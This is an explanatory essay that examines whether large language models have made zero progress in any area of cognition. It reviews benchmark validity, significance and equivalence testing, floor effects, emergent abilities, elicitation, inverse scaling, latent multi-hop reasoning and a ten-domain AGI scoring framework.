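# Do large language models make zero progress in any area of cognition?

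## The claim and what it could mean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. It is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, software feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After enough repetitions over an enormous body of writing, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then usually train it further on examples of instructions properly followed and on problems whose answers a program can check. Many models now take images and sound as well. Transformer's article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* says that, mechanically, an LLM still just predicts the next token, but that predicting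 as well as current models do has required them to build complex representations of language.

Training then normally ends, and the model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Within a conversation, the model can draw on new information only through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. These windows have become large. The technical report on Qwen3-VL, a model that handles text and video, equates 256,000 tokens with 30 minutes of video and a million tokens with about two hours, in a passage Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. When asked about a single frame planted in a video, the model answered correctly every time for videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5% of the time for videos of about two hours. Once a conversation or job outgrows the window, the model can't access the earlier part unless it has been saved elsewhere.

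The system does that saving. It consists of the trained network together with its tools, notes, memory files and controlling software, while the model is the trained network alone. If a model writes a note on Monday and rereads it on Tuesday, its weights are the same on both days, but the system can do something on Tuesday that it could not do before. Part of the disagreement over whether LLMs can learn is about whether to call this learning.

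Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to compare models. The software that runs a model through a benchmark, called the harness, controls what information the model receives and keeps and which actions it can take, so the score depends partly on the harness.

### Six problems, "no progress"

Benchmark scores in mathematics and programming have climbed steeply. Some writers nevertheless hold that certain mental abilities have not advanced at all. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post of 22 November on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an unusually explicit version. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as competently as a human. Bouchard lists six research problems that stand in its way and writes that LLMs "have made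 no progress on any of these problems":

- Hierarchical planning, which means planning a task that contains other tasks. Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which includes stepping over the cat.
- Continual learning, or going on learning after release. Current models train for a time and then stop for good.
- Learning from video. Text comes in units that already carry meaning, whereas a single pixel carries almost none, and predicting video pixel by pixel leads to an explosion of possible combinations.
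- Data efficiency, or how little data a learner needs. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, started from 971,000 recorded human games, about 18.5 years of play at ten minutes a game, and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years.
- Generalization, or coping with what the training data hardly covered. A network trained on 1,000 photographs of bananas may or may not recognise a cartoon banana.
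- Reliability. A process that people get right 99.999% of the time gains little from a machine that gets it right 90% of the time, because someone has to check all the output.

Most of the concrete evidence in this list concerns systems other than LLMs. AlphaStar is a game-playing program, and the banana examples concern image classifiers. The post never compares an older LLM with a newer one on any of the six problems, which a claim about progress would seem to require.

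Bouchard leaves it out on the grounds that progress on basic research problems is, for now, best judged qualitatively, by reading the research. Bouchard argues that turning a poorly understood idea into a number too early produces a bad number. An example would be defining happiness as how often a person smiles in a day. In the comments on the post, Bouchard adds that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus score well above 100 on IQ tests, and that nobody concludes from this that they are general intelligences. The warning is fair, and it applies to much of the evidence on both sides of this question. But it doesn't settle what a qualitative judge should look for, and Bouchard's own verdict changes from "no progress" to "minimal progress" later in the post.

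Readers noticed. A commenter with the username tobycrisford objected two days later that o3, an OpenAI model, had reached human level on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a pattern from a couple of examples. Surely that was some progress on generalization and data efficiency. Bouchard conceded a good deal in reply. AI systems do improve on both in incremental ways, and in "some very technical sense" almost any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in generalization, data efficiency and reliability. But this, Bouchard went on, misses the substance. Someone who climbs a tree is closer to the Moon than a friend on the ground and no closer to getting there. (Bouchard credits the analogy, with some doubt, to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.)

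### Rising scores without the right algorithms

Other sceptics expect LLMs' scores to rise on every type of task from the start, and to keep rising for as long as developers can supply more data and computing power. They would expect newer models to outscore older ones even on a toy benchmark for producing scientific innovations, if someone built one. But they hold that LLMs make no progress on a set of cognitive algorithms, internal procedures that allow a mind to complete certain tasks with dramatically less computation, because LLMs never had them.

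The claim is based on a picture of the mind as several modules. On this view, training makes some modules so powerful that they make up for the missing ones. This substitution would work for everything if resources were unlimited, but LLMs would run short of data and computing power before it reached the hardest kinds of work, such as original research. Every score would keep rising until then. *A Bear Case* (March 2025) by Thane Ruthenis makes a related prediction about tools that work well in fixed settings and fail outside them, which belongs with the evidence on long tasks.

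Both versions lead to the conclusion that LLMs are not on the way to general intelligence. Saying "no progress" without qualification also makes a prediction about scores, which those who say that an algorithm is missing have so far not done.

### Four readings

The sentence "LLMs have made no progress in this area" can carry at least four meanings.

| Reading | What it asserts | Everyday example |
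|---|---|---|
| No change in scores | Newer models do no better than older ones on a test of the ability | A pupil sits an equally hard spelling test every term and gets 12 words out of 40 each time |
| Slow change | Scores rise, but too slowly to matter for some purpose | Someone saves £10 a month towards a £300,000 house, which will take 2,500 years |
| Remaining gap | Models still do worse than people | A learner driver stalls less often each week and would still fail the driving test |
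| Missing mechanism | Models lack the internal process that the ability depends on, whatever their scores | A traveller memorises ever larger phrasebooks and copes with more and more situations, but never learns the grammar |

Even a small real rise in scores on a sound test refutes the claim of no change. Slow change is harder to define, because "too slowly" has no meaning until someone says what the progress is for and by when. Bouchard also gives up the most natural use of the slow-change claim, which is to extrapolate from it. Bouchard notes that extending the "minimal progress" of recent years forward would put the solutions centuries away, but rejects that inference, arguing that nobody should extrapolate a trend without a theory of what causes it.

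A remaining gap between models and people is not evidence of no progress, though it is often presented that way. Human scores on a fixed test hardly change from year to year, so any rise in a model's score towards the human level narrows the gap. A model that goes from 5% to 70% on a test where people score 95% has improved a great deal and is still behind. Bouchard says that the image classifiers of 2025 are "no closer" than those of 2015 to the proficiency of human sight, but acknowledges in the same comment that their test scores have risen. The remark must therefore be about how the classifiers see rather than how they score.

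The remaining reading is that LLMs lack a mechanism, and a rising score does not refute it, because the traveller's success rate rises too. Much of the argument under Bouchard's post comes from one side talking about scores and the other about mechanisms. For example, Ben West, another commenter, offered a bet in which a video model from 2023 and one from 2025 would get the same two prompts, and neutral judges would decide which made the more realistic videos. Bouchard answered with a different bet, a $10 donation to charity on whether an expert in deep learning would agree that typical LLMs had made at most trivial progress on learning from video by methods that avoid predicting pixels. Both could have won, because West was betting that the output had improved and Bouchard that the method behind it was still the wrong one.

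### What could count against a missing mechanism

The missing-mechanism reading needs its own test, because a claim that no result could contradict would not be worth much. For some of the six problems, the test is fairly direct because the mechanism can be described in engineering terms. For example, if continual learning means that a model's weights keep changing usefully after release, researchers can check whether they do. A widely used model that kept acquiring lasting skills in its weights without losing old ones would show that this mechanism is not missing, at least under that definition.

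Video is a partly similar case. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued for a design that compresses its input into a more abstract state and discards unnecessary detail, instead of reproducing every word or pixel as a generative model would, as Transformer explains. Asked what would count as progress on video, Bouchard named V-JEPA 2, a Meta model built on LeCun's idea, as a possibility, but wanted to hear from independent experts first. Bouchard saw its promise in the technical idea and where further research might take it, and on this view higher benchmark scores would not be enough. But V-JEPA 2 is an alternative to the LLM approach, so its success would count as progress in AI but would not affect the claim about LLMs.

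Generalization and the making of new ideas are harder to test for, since nobody can point to the part of a network that should produce them. The test has to be a task that recall alone cannot do. A commenter in Cole Wyeth's thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, *@Daniel Kokotajlo easily won our bet on task lengths*, gives one such criterion for mathematics. The commenter expects that LLMs might become useful for proving or disproving conjectures, but not for coming up with new mathematical concepts. Proving a useful new conjecture would be consistent with this view, whereas coming up with a new concept would count against it. Another proposal is to train a model on data that discusses momentum and rotation but never mentions angular momentum, then see whether it can work out the missing physics from a few examples and time to think. This experiment would be expensive, but it would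 separate recall from discovery far better than an ordinary exam does.

The cognitive-algorithms version suggests a further test, because it is a claim about how much data and computation LLMs need. If LLMs reach a given level of skill only by brute force, they should continue to need far more of both than an efficient procedure would. A sudden, large drop in these requirements would suggest that something like the missing procedure had appeared. A gradual drop would be hard to interpret, since better engineering can also reduce the data and computation that brute force needs.

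There are two objections to the missing-mechanism reading as people commonly use it. First, critics have often argued from the design of LLMs that they could not do some task, and models have then done it, sometimes by a different method. An argument that LLMs cannot do something in the human way does not show that they cannot do it at all. Second, the reading tends to explain failures only after they happen. Its proponents can attribute any failure to the problem being too far from the training data, and any success to its being close enough. Unless they say in advance which problems are too far, the theory fits every outcome.

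Some views about how LLMs work make testable predictions, and the people who hold them sometimes have to change their minds. Wyeth published a model of how LLMs work and wrote less than a year later that it "already does not seem to hold up very well". Wyeth had underestimated how far models could improve by writing out long chains of reasoning, and had doubted that the techniques behind text prediction would carry over to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Wyeth still saw long sequences of decisions, as in playing Pokémon, as the biggest weakness, though perhaps a temporary one.

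The underlying disagreement is about whether these abilities come in degrees. If a network either has the procedure for generalizing or lacks it, then "no progress" is true until a network has it, and scores before then are irrelevant. The commenter tobycrisford argued instead that LLMs have always generalized a little, because any coherent reply that does not appear word for word in the training data requires it, and that o3 generalized better than GPT-3 could have. Bouchard agrees that there is a little generalization, and traces it as far back as the image classifiers of 2012. Once both sides accept that there is some generalization and that the amount can grow, "zero" can only mean "close to zero."

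### Fixing the area first

Whether an area shows zero progress also depends on how narrowly someone defines it. Suppose a researcher divides an ability into 100 narrow tasks and compares two models, the newer of which is better at all of them, but each task independently has a 5% chance of showing no gain because the test is small and noisy. The chance that at least one task shows no gain is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Every ability, if divided finely enough, also includes something that has not improved, even if it is only a single question that every model still gets wrong.

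Broad categories have the opposite defect. If one of the 100 tasks improves by 50 points and the other 99 don't change, the average score rises by half a point. A category as broad as "reasoning" or "language" will therefore almost never show zero progress while developers are improving anything within it. A sceptic or an enthusiast who can choose the size of the area after seeing the results can always reach the conclusion they prefer.

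Bouchard's six problems do not settle what counts as an area of cognition, because they are of different kinds. Hierarchical planning is an ability, video is a source of training material, data efficiency is a ratio between the data a learner uses and the skill it reaches, and reliability is a property that any ability can have more or less of. Anyone who says reliability has not improved has to specify the task, because a model may have become dependable at one task and stayed erratic at another. Published schemes that divide cognition into ten parts at least define the areas before the results come in. Examples are the domains on which researchers scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind's list of faculties.

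Even within a single area, a benchmark covers only some of the problems. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that language, reasoning, coding and image recognition are so vast and so hard to characterise that nobody can draw a representative sample of problems from them, and the samples that researchers do draw lean towards common and simple problems. A score can therefore rise because models get better at the easy problems in an area, even if they make no progress on the hard ones. Scores on a test made only of very hard problems can also stay near zero while models improve on all the easier ones.

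## What evidence would show zero progress

To show that LLMs have made no progress in some area, a researcher would have to give an older and a newer model the same test and find that they do equally well. But models of different ability can get equal scores. The test may measure something else, or be so hard or so easy that every model gets the same mark. It may have too few questions to reveal a difference. The newer model may need a different prompt to do its best, or the older one may have met the questions in training. The researcher has to rule out all of these explanations and then find the same result on a second test that other people built, because any single test can have quirks nobody has noticed.

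### Whether the test measures the ability

Anyone can build a test on which better models do worse by swapping the labels on a set of true-or-false questions. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Inverse Scaling*, about a contest they ran to find tests on which larger models score lower than smaller ones. To guard against wrong labels, they had crowd workers answer at least 50 items from each winning test, and the workers agreed with the answer key 98% to 100% of the time. Other benchmarks have more labeling errors. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, cites an analysis that found 30% of the labels in a Google dataset of emotions to be wrong. A model that answered everything correctly would score about 70% against such a key. If a model had scored higher by matching some of the wrong labels, it would appear to get worse when it began answering everything correctly.

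A test can be too narrow even if its answer key has no errors. False-belief questions ask, for example, where someone who left the room will look for an object that another person moved in the meantime. In a study that Fodor describes, GPT-4 got 0% on two of five variants of the task and nearly 100% on others that differed only slightly. A researcher who chose one of the failed variants would have measured the effect of the wording as much as the ability.

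Fodor complains more broadly that few benchmarks come with evidence that a high score predicts anything outside the test. He directs this at people who are impressed by rising scores, but it applies equally to flat scores. If nobody knows what a benchmark measures, flat scores on it can't show whether the ability has improved.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no change"

Even if the test is valid, a newer model that solves none of its 50 problems may still have improved. A model with a true success rate of 6% would fail all 50 about one time in 22, since 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045. By the usual 95% standard, a score of zero out of 50 is therefore consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. (This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of problems.) If the older model's true rate was 0.5%, the newer model's could be more than ten times as high even though it solved none of the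 problems.

Small differences between low scores are just as uncertain. If an older model gets 10% on 200 items and a newer one gets 12%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/200) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −4 to +8. Because this interval includes zero, a conventional significance test finds no significant difference. But it also includes +8, which would nearly double the older model's score. Anyone who reports this as "no improvement" is treating a failure to detect a change as if it were the detection of no change. With 200 items per model, the test would miss a real rise from 10% to 12% about nine times in ten.

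An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher names a margin in advance, say 2 points, and starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large. The data then have to reject two possibilities separately, that the newer model is better by 2 points or more and that it is worse by 2 points or more. If they reject both, the models are equivalent to within 2 points. The number of items each model has to answer is roughly

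n ≈ 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / d²,

where p is the score both models share and d is the margin. The 1.645 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 1.282 from wanting an 80% chance of passing when the models really are equal. For p = 0.10 and d = 0.02, n is about 3,900.

Widening the margin to 5 points reduces the number of questions needed to about 620. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question also reduces it, because the models often succeed and fail on the same ones. If they disagree on only 4% of the questions, about 860 are enough for the 2-point margin. McKenzie and colleagues required at least 300 examples per test in their contest and recommended about 1,000, which they judged enough to make a trend across model sizes clear, but proving that there is no trend takes more.

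No finite test can establish a change of exactly zero. Even a successful equivalence test shows only that the change is smaller than the margin. Someone who claims zero progress therefore has to state, before seeing the scores, how small a change they would count as none.

### Scores stuck at the floor or the ceiling

Many hard tasks require a model to get every one of a series of steps right. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A newer model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. On a test of 50 such tasks, the newer model will still score zero about a quarter of the time (0.972⁵⁰ ≈ 0.24), and the older one almost always will. This is a floor effect, in which a test is so hard that even a large improvement may not raise the score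 above zero.

One remedy is partial credit. The examiner scores every step separately, starting each from a correct position so that an early mistake does not spoil the rest. The 50 tasks then yield 500 scored steps, of which the older model should get about 250 right and the newer one about 350, which is a clear difference. But this score no longer measures the ability to complete a whole task, which may be what the sceptic cares about.

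Another remedy is to let each model try every task many times. With 100 attempts at each of the 50 tasks, the older model should succeed about 5 times in total and the newer one about 140. These repeats give a better estimate of each model's success rate on those 50 tasks, but they don't replace having more tasks. They also add little information if the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

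The examiner can also measure the probability a model assigns to the right answer. If the older model assigned it 0.1% and the newer one 2%, both would usually answer wrongly, even though the newer one had improved twentyfold on this measure. The winning tests in the contest run by McKenzie and colleagues used scores based on such probabilities. Most averaged the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct response, which falls from 6.9 to 3.9 in this example. Outside examiners can use this method only if the developer lets them see the probabilities.

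A test can also miss progress if its questions are too easy. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-6 Astra, on 37 tests. Both scored 100% on arithmetic, so that test could not show whether the newer model had improved.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the ten-step example, a third model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the whole task 35% of the time. Across the three models, per-step accuracy rises evenly from 50% to 70% to 90%, but the success rate on the whole task goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, which looks like a sudden leap.

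Researchers argued for some years over whether such leaps were real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and models above a certain size scored far better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that more than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, which treats an answer with a single wrong digit as entirely wrong, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first. When they rescored arithmetic by how much of each answer was wrong, scores improved steadily with model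 size. With more test items, they also found that small models that had seemed to score zero were slightly above chance.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues complicated this reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size, and found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until prediction improved past a threshold, even with continuous scoring. Finer scoring therefore reveals progress on many tasks that seemed to show none, but perhaps not on all of them. In either case, a long run of scores near zero is poor evidence that the next model will also score near zero.

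### Getting each model's best

Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model to perform at its best, and differences in it can easily outweigh differences between models. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 46% to 60% and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 from 17% to 31%. The numbers contain no hint about the answer, but the network may use the extra positions for further computation. A tester who didn't try this would have recorded little more than half the score Opus 4 could reach.

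A fair comparison may therefore need different prompts for different models. The filler helped the most capable models most, so giving every model a bare prompt would have understated the gap between old and new models. Greenblatt tested each model with filler, with the question repeated five times, and with neither, and counted its best result. Filler can also lower scores. It raised GPT-6 Astra's score on competition mathematics by up to 12 points, but ten filler tokens lowered its score by 14 points on a set of numerical questions about scheming. The harness needs as much care as the prompt, because the choice of harness alone can greatly change a model's score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3.

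When testing a claim of zero progress, getting the newer model to perform at its best matters most. If the examiner tries hard to do this with the older model but only casually with the newer one, the test may miss a real improvement.

### Larger models and newer models

Researchers can look for progress across model sizes or across years. Models of different sizes in one family usually share a design and training method, so if scores don't improve with size, making the model bigger did not help under that design and method. Models from different years may also differ in data, later training and design. The claim that LLMs have made no progress is about change over time, so evidence about size bears on it only to the extent that progress comes from size alone.

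The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest run by McKenzie and colleagues, produced the best-known cases in which larger models did worse than smaller ones. It drew 99 submissions, of which 11 won prizes. The organisers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that differed in training computation by a factor of about 100,000.

One winning test, hindsight neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. All the examples in the prompt describe good bets that won or bad bets that lost. The final question describes a bet whose result did not match its odds, such as a good bet that lost. The right answer depends on the odds, but the examples make it easy to judge by the result. Another winning test asks the model to repeat a sentence with a typo, and larger models are more likely to correct it. In both tests, the larger model is better at something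 that interferes with the task, either picking up a pattern from examples or predicting how sentences normally go.

Many of these trends reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran all eleven tests on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Scores fell throughout as models grew on only four tests. On six, they fell and then rose, and on one they rose throughout. To explain the reversals, the researchers speculate that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium models do the distracting one, and large models can ignore it.

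Better prompting removed the remaining declines. With one worked example in the prompt, the curves for three of the four tests became U-shaped and the fourth became flat. When the example also included written reasoning, models of every size scored almost 100% on a test of simple logical inference, so the curve was flat because there was almost no room to improve. However, a U-shaped curve can end low. In the original set-up, PaLM's largest model often did no better than its smallest, and on some tests even the best model scored close to chance.

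Inverse scaling has since appeared elsewhere. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate as they spend more computation reasoning before they answer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in standard benchmarks, between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark, on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters (weights) scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41% to 54%. The effect looks large partly because the problems were chosen for showing it, so new problems of the same kind would be a stronger test. Even if the effect is as large as measured, it concerns model size within a family, and a newer model of any size could still do better.

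### Two-step reasoning without writing anything down

A well-documented flat result concerns a small but basic skill, silently combining two known facts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a person first recalls that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recalls who his mother is. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used 45,595 such prompts to look for these two steps inside LLaMA-2, a family of Meta models.

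For the first step, the researchers swapped the song for another and checked whether the model's internal state pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder when the right song was in the prompt. For the second, they nudged the internal state towards Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance alone would give a frequency of 0.5 in both cases. The table gives the highest frequency found in any layer of each model.

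| Size of LLaMA-2 | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Larger models performed the first step more often, but not the second. Yang and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding by Ofir Press and colleagues that models, as they grew, improved faster at answering the separate questions than the combined one. Yang and colleagues concluded that scaling as then practised might have limits here, and that better silent reasoning might need different training data, training objectives or model designs.

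With so many prompts, sampling error is a minor worry, but the measurement is narrow. It follows a single route through the network, and the model may combine facts by others, so the researchers say they may have underestimated the ability. It counts how often a nudge helps at all but doesn't check whether the final answer is right. It also covers only one family of models released at one time, so it can't show whether models have progressed over the years.

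Later tests of final answers gave mixed results at first. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models including GPT-4o on invented facts, so that memorised answers could not help. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. In its survey of earlier work, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes a persistent gap between knowing two facts and combining them.

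Greenblatt then compared models from different years on new questions about real facts, designed so that giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did better than roughly chance on four-step questions. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because Google does not let users switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this but thinks there is a small chance that some reasoning went unseen. The result also depends on which models are compared. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so comparing only those two would have shown a decline.

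The rise continued with GPT-6 Astra. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, without letting them write out their reasoning. Astra later took 37 of these tests. It scored 100% on a lookup task with up to ten linked steps, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. Astra had a different instruction and only one attempt per question, while GPT-5.5 had eight, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 37-point gap on 1,000 questions.

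The size of the overall improvement is much less certain, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests. The testers estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that Astra could complete without written reasoning in half of its attempts. Using only the short-answer tests, they got 2.5 hours. The estimate fell to 19 minutes when they added ten imaginary harder tests and assumed a score of zero on each. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

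In a smaller experiment, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 new prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. One question required the models to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra got it right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol was never right. Both models scored zero at decoding a message in cipher, so a test using only that prompt would have shown no difference between them. Subramani calls the study unsystematic, and the prompts are not a representative sample.

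Astra's gain may come from its design. Subramani describes the model as a looped transformer, a network that passes information through some of its layers more than once. A loop could give the network a second chance to look up a fact after it has worked out which fact it needs. OpenAI instead attributes the gain to the model's greater intelligence, an explanation Subramani finds unconvincing. If the loop is responsible, a change of design improved the second step, and Yang and colleagues could still be right that size alone did not improve it in LLaMA-2.

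### Refuting the claim and proving it

The claim that an area has seen no progress covers every sound test of that area. A clear improvement by newer models on one such test refutes it, but a flat result on one test does not rule out improvement on others. Greenblatt's comparison refutes the claim for the silent combination of well-known facts, even if some of the exact figures are doubtful. It does not refute the claim for reasoning in general, because it measures only that one ability.

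A sceptic could still build a strong case without strict proof. Scores would have to stay within a narrow margin, stated in advance, for several years on at least two independent tests. They would also have to be well away from zero and 100%, and come from several developers' models, with serious attempts to get the best performance from each model.

All this assumes that rising scores reflect rising ability, which is sometimes false. If the training data contain test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination, a model can score well by reproducing memorised answers. Fodor reports that GPT-4 scored 65% on public physics questions from a benchmark called SciEval and 26% on newly generated ones. The new questions may have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop, but a drop that large shows that the public score is unreliable by itself. Contamination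 usually inflates newer models' scores more, since more tests have been published by the time developers train them. It can also make scores look flat despite real progress, if the older model had memorised the test and the newer model's developer had removed it from the training data.

Targeted training raises benchmark scores even when the model hasn't seen the test questions. In one study that Fodor cites, training LLMs on practice sets for question answering and text comprehension doubled their performance, and training on some benchmarks made them worse at others. Fodor compares this to coaching for IQ tests, which raises a person's score but makes it a poorer guide to how they will do at anything else.

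New questions are the usual check against memorised answers. Subramani suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the problems in the published tests, but dropped most of that suspicion after Astra also did well on newly written questions. But new questions of a familiar type cannot rule out that the model was trained on that type. A developer could train a model on thousands of puzzles about atomic numbers and airports, and it would then do well on new ones. To find out whether the model had become better at combining facts, an examiner would need questions that require the same skill in a form the developer had not trained it on.

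## Tests that cover many areas at once

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines ten domains of cognition in advance and scores two OpenAI models on them, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Each domain is worth 10 points, so a model that scored 100 would be an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, but the scores in three of the ten domains did not change.

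The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century using a statistical method called factor analysis. Researchers give many people many tests and look for scores that correlate. If people who define words well also tend to spell well, but are not especially good at rotating shapes in their heads, the first two tests probably draw on an ability that the third does not. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and narrow ones such as repeating a list of digits at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory.

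Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks for each narrow ability, with sample questions and sometimes a benchmark and a pass mark. A person can work through the tasks by hand and judge the answers, so two graders may reach different totals. All ten domains count equally. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems is a good predictor of how people do on other tests, but the researchers did not want to assume this holds for AI.

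| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
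| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

At least 10 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained come from vision and hearing, which the version of GPT-4 in this comparison lacked. It is debatable whether that is progress in cognition or the addition of two senses. The 13 points gained in mathematics and reasoning are easier to interpret as progress in cognition.

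### Why three domains stayed put

To test storage, the examiner gives the model something new, such as a phone number, a 3,000-word story or an invented cipher. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences (a week's worth for some tasks), the examiner asks about it in a new session with external tools switched off. Neither model can pass, because its weights are fixed and the new session starts with an empty context window. A far more intelligent model built the same way would also get zero.

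A system that reloads its own notes could earn the points, depending on whether the notes file counts as an external tool. The rule's example of such a tool is internet search. The zero is therefore well supported for the model alone but less certain for a system that includes the notes. The tests of learning from practice address how well such notes work.

Retrieval has 6 points for fluency and 4 for avoiding false statements. Fluency has six parts, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute. A model gets a point for each part where it at least matches a typical well-educated adult, and both models got four. They probably missed the points for naming objects in a live slideshow and sketching many designs quickly, since the other four parts need only text.

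For the remaining 4 points, a model must give false answers to less than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, without looking anything up. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) put GPT-5's rate above 30% in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a commentary whose first author also worked on the framework. A model that cut its rate from 60% to 6% would still earn none of these points. They add that Anthropic's Claude models gave far fewer false answers than OpenAI's and were approaching the human rate. The unchanged score may therefore reflect OpenAI's models more than LLMs in general, and later evidence on false statements is a better guide.

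Speed has ten parts worth a point each, and a model earns the point by being at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, counting any time it spends reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both passed on reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and failed on the other seven, which include reacting to a signal, spotting a small difference and moving a mouse pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues describe GPT-4's speed in tasks involving images and sound as nonexistent, but GPT-5's as slow. Doing a task slowly is progress over not being able to do it at all, but both earn zero points.

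### Equal scores, unequal models

The framework's ten domains contain 47 separately scored abilities. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on 18 of them and tied on 29. Both models got full marks in ten of the ties and zero in 18. In the remaining tie, on fluency, both scored 4 out of 6. Two models that both get zero or full marks can still differ in ability.

Both models scored the maximum 2 out of 2 on textual working memory, although GPT-5 can handle much longer documents. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the improvement appears under reading instead.

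Many of the zeros come from high pass marks. On Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a pattern, a model gets zero below the human median, 1 point from the 50th percentile and 2 from the 90th. A model could rise from the 1st percentile to the 49th and still get zero. Visual reasoning requires more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got zero. According to Khoja and Hiscott, scores on part of one of these benchmarks, SPACE, rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from May 2024) to 70.8% for GPT-5, still below the pass mark. People average 88.9%.

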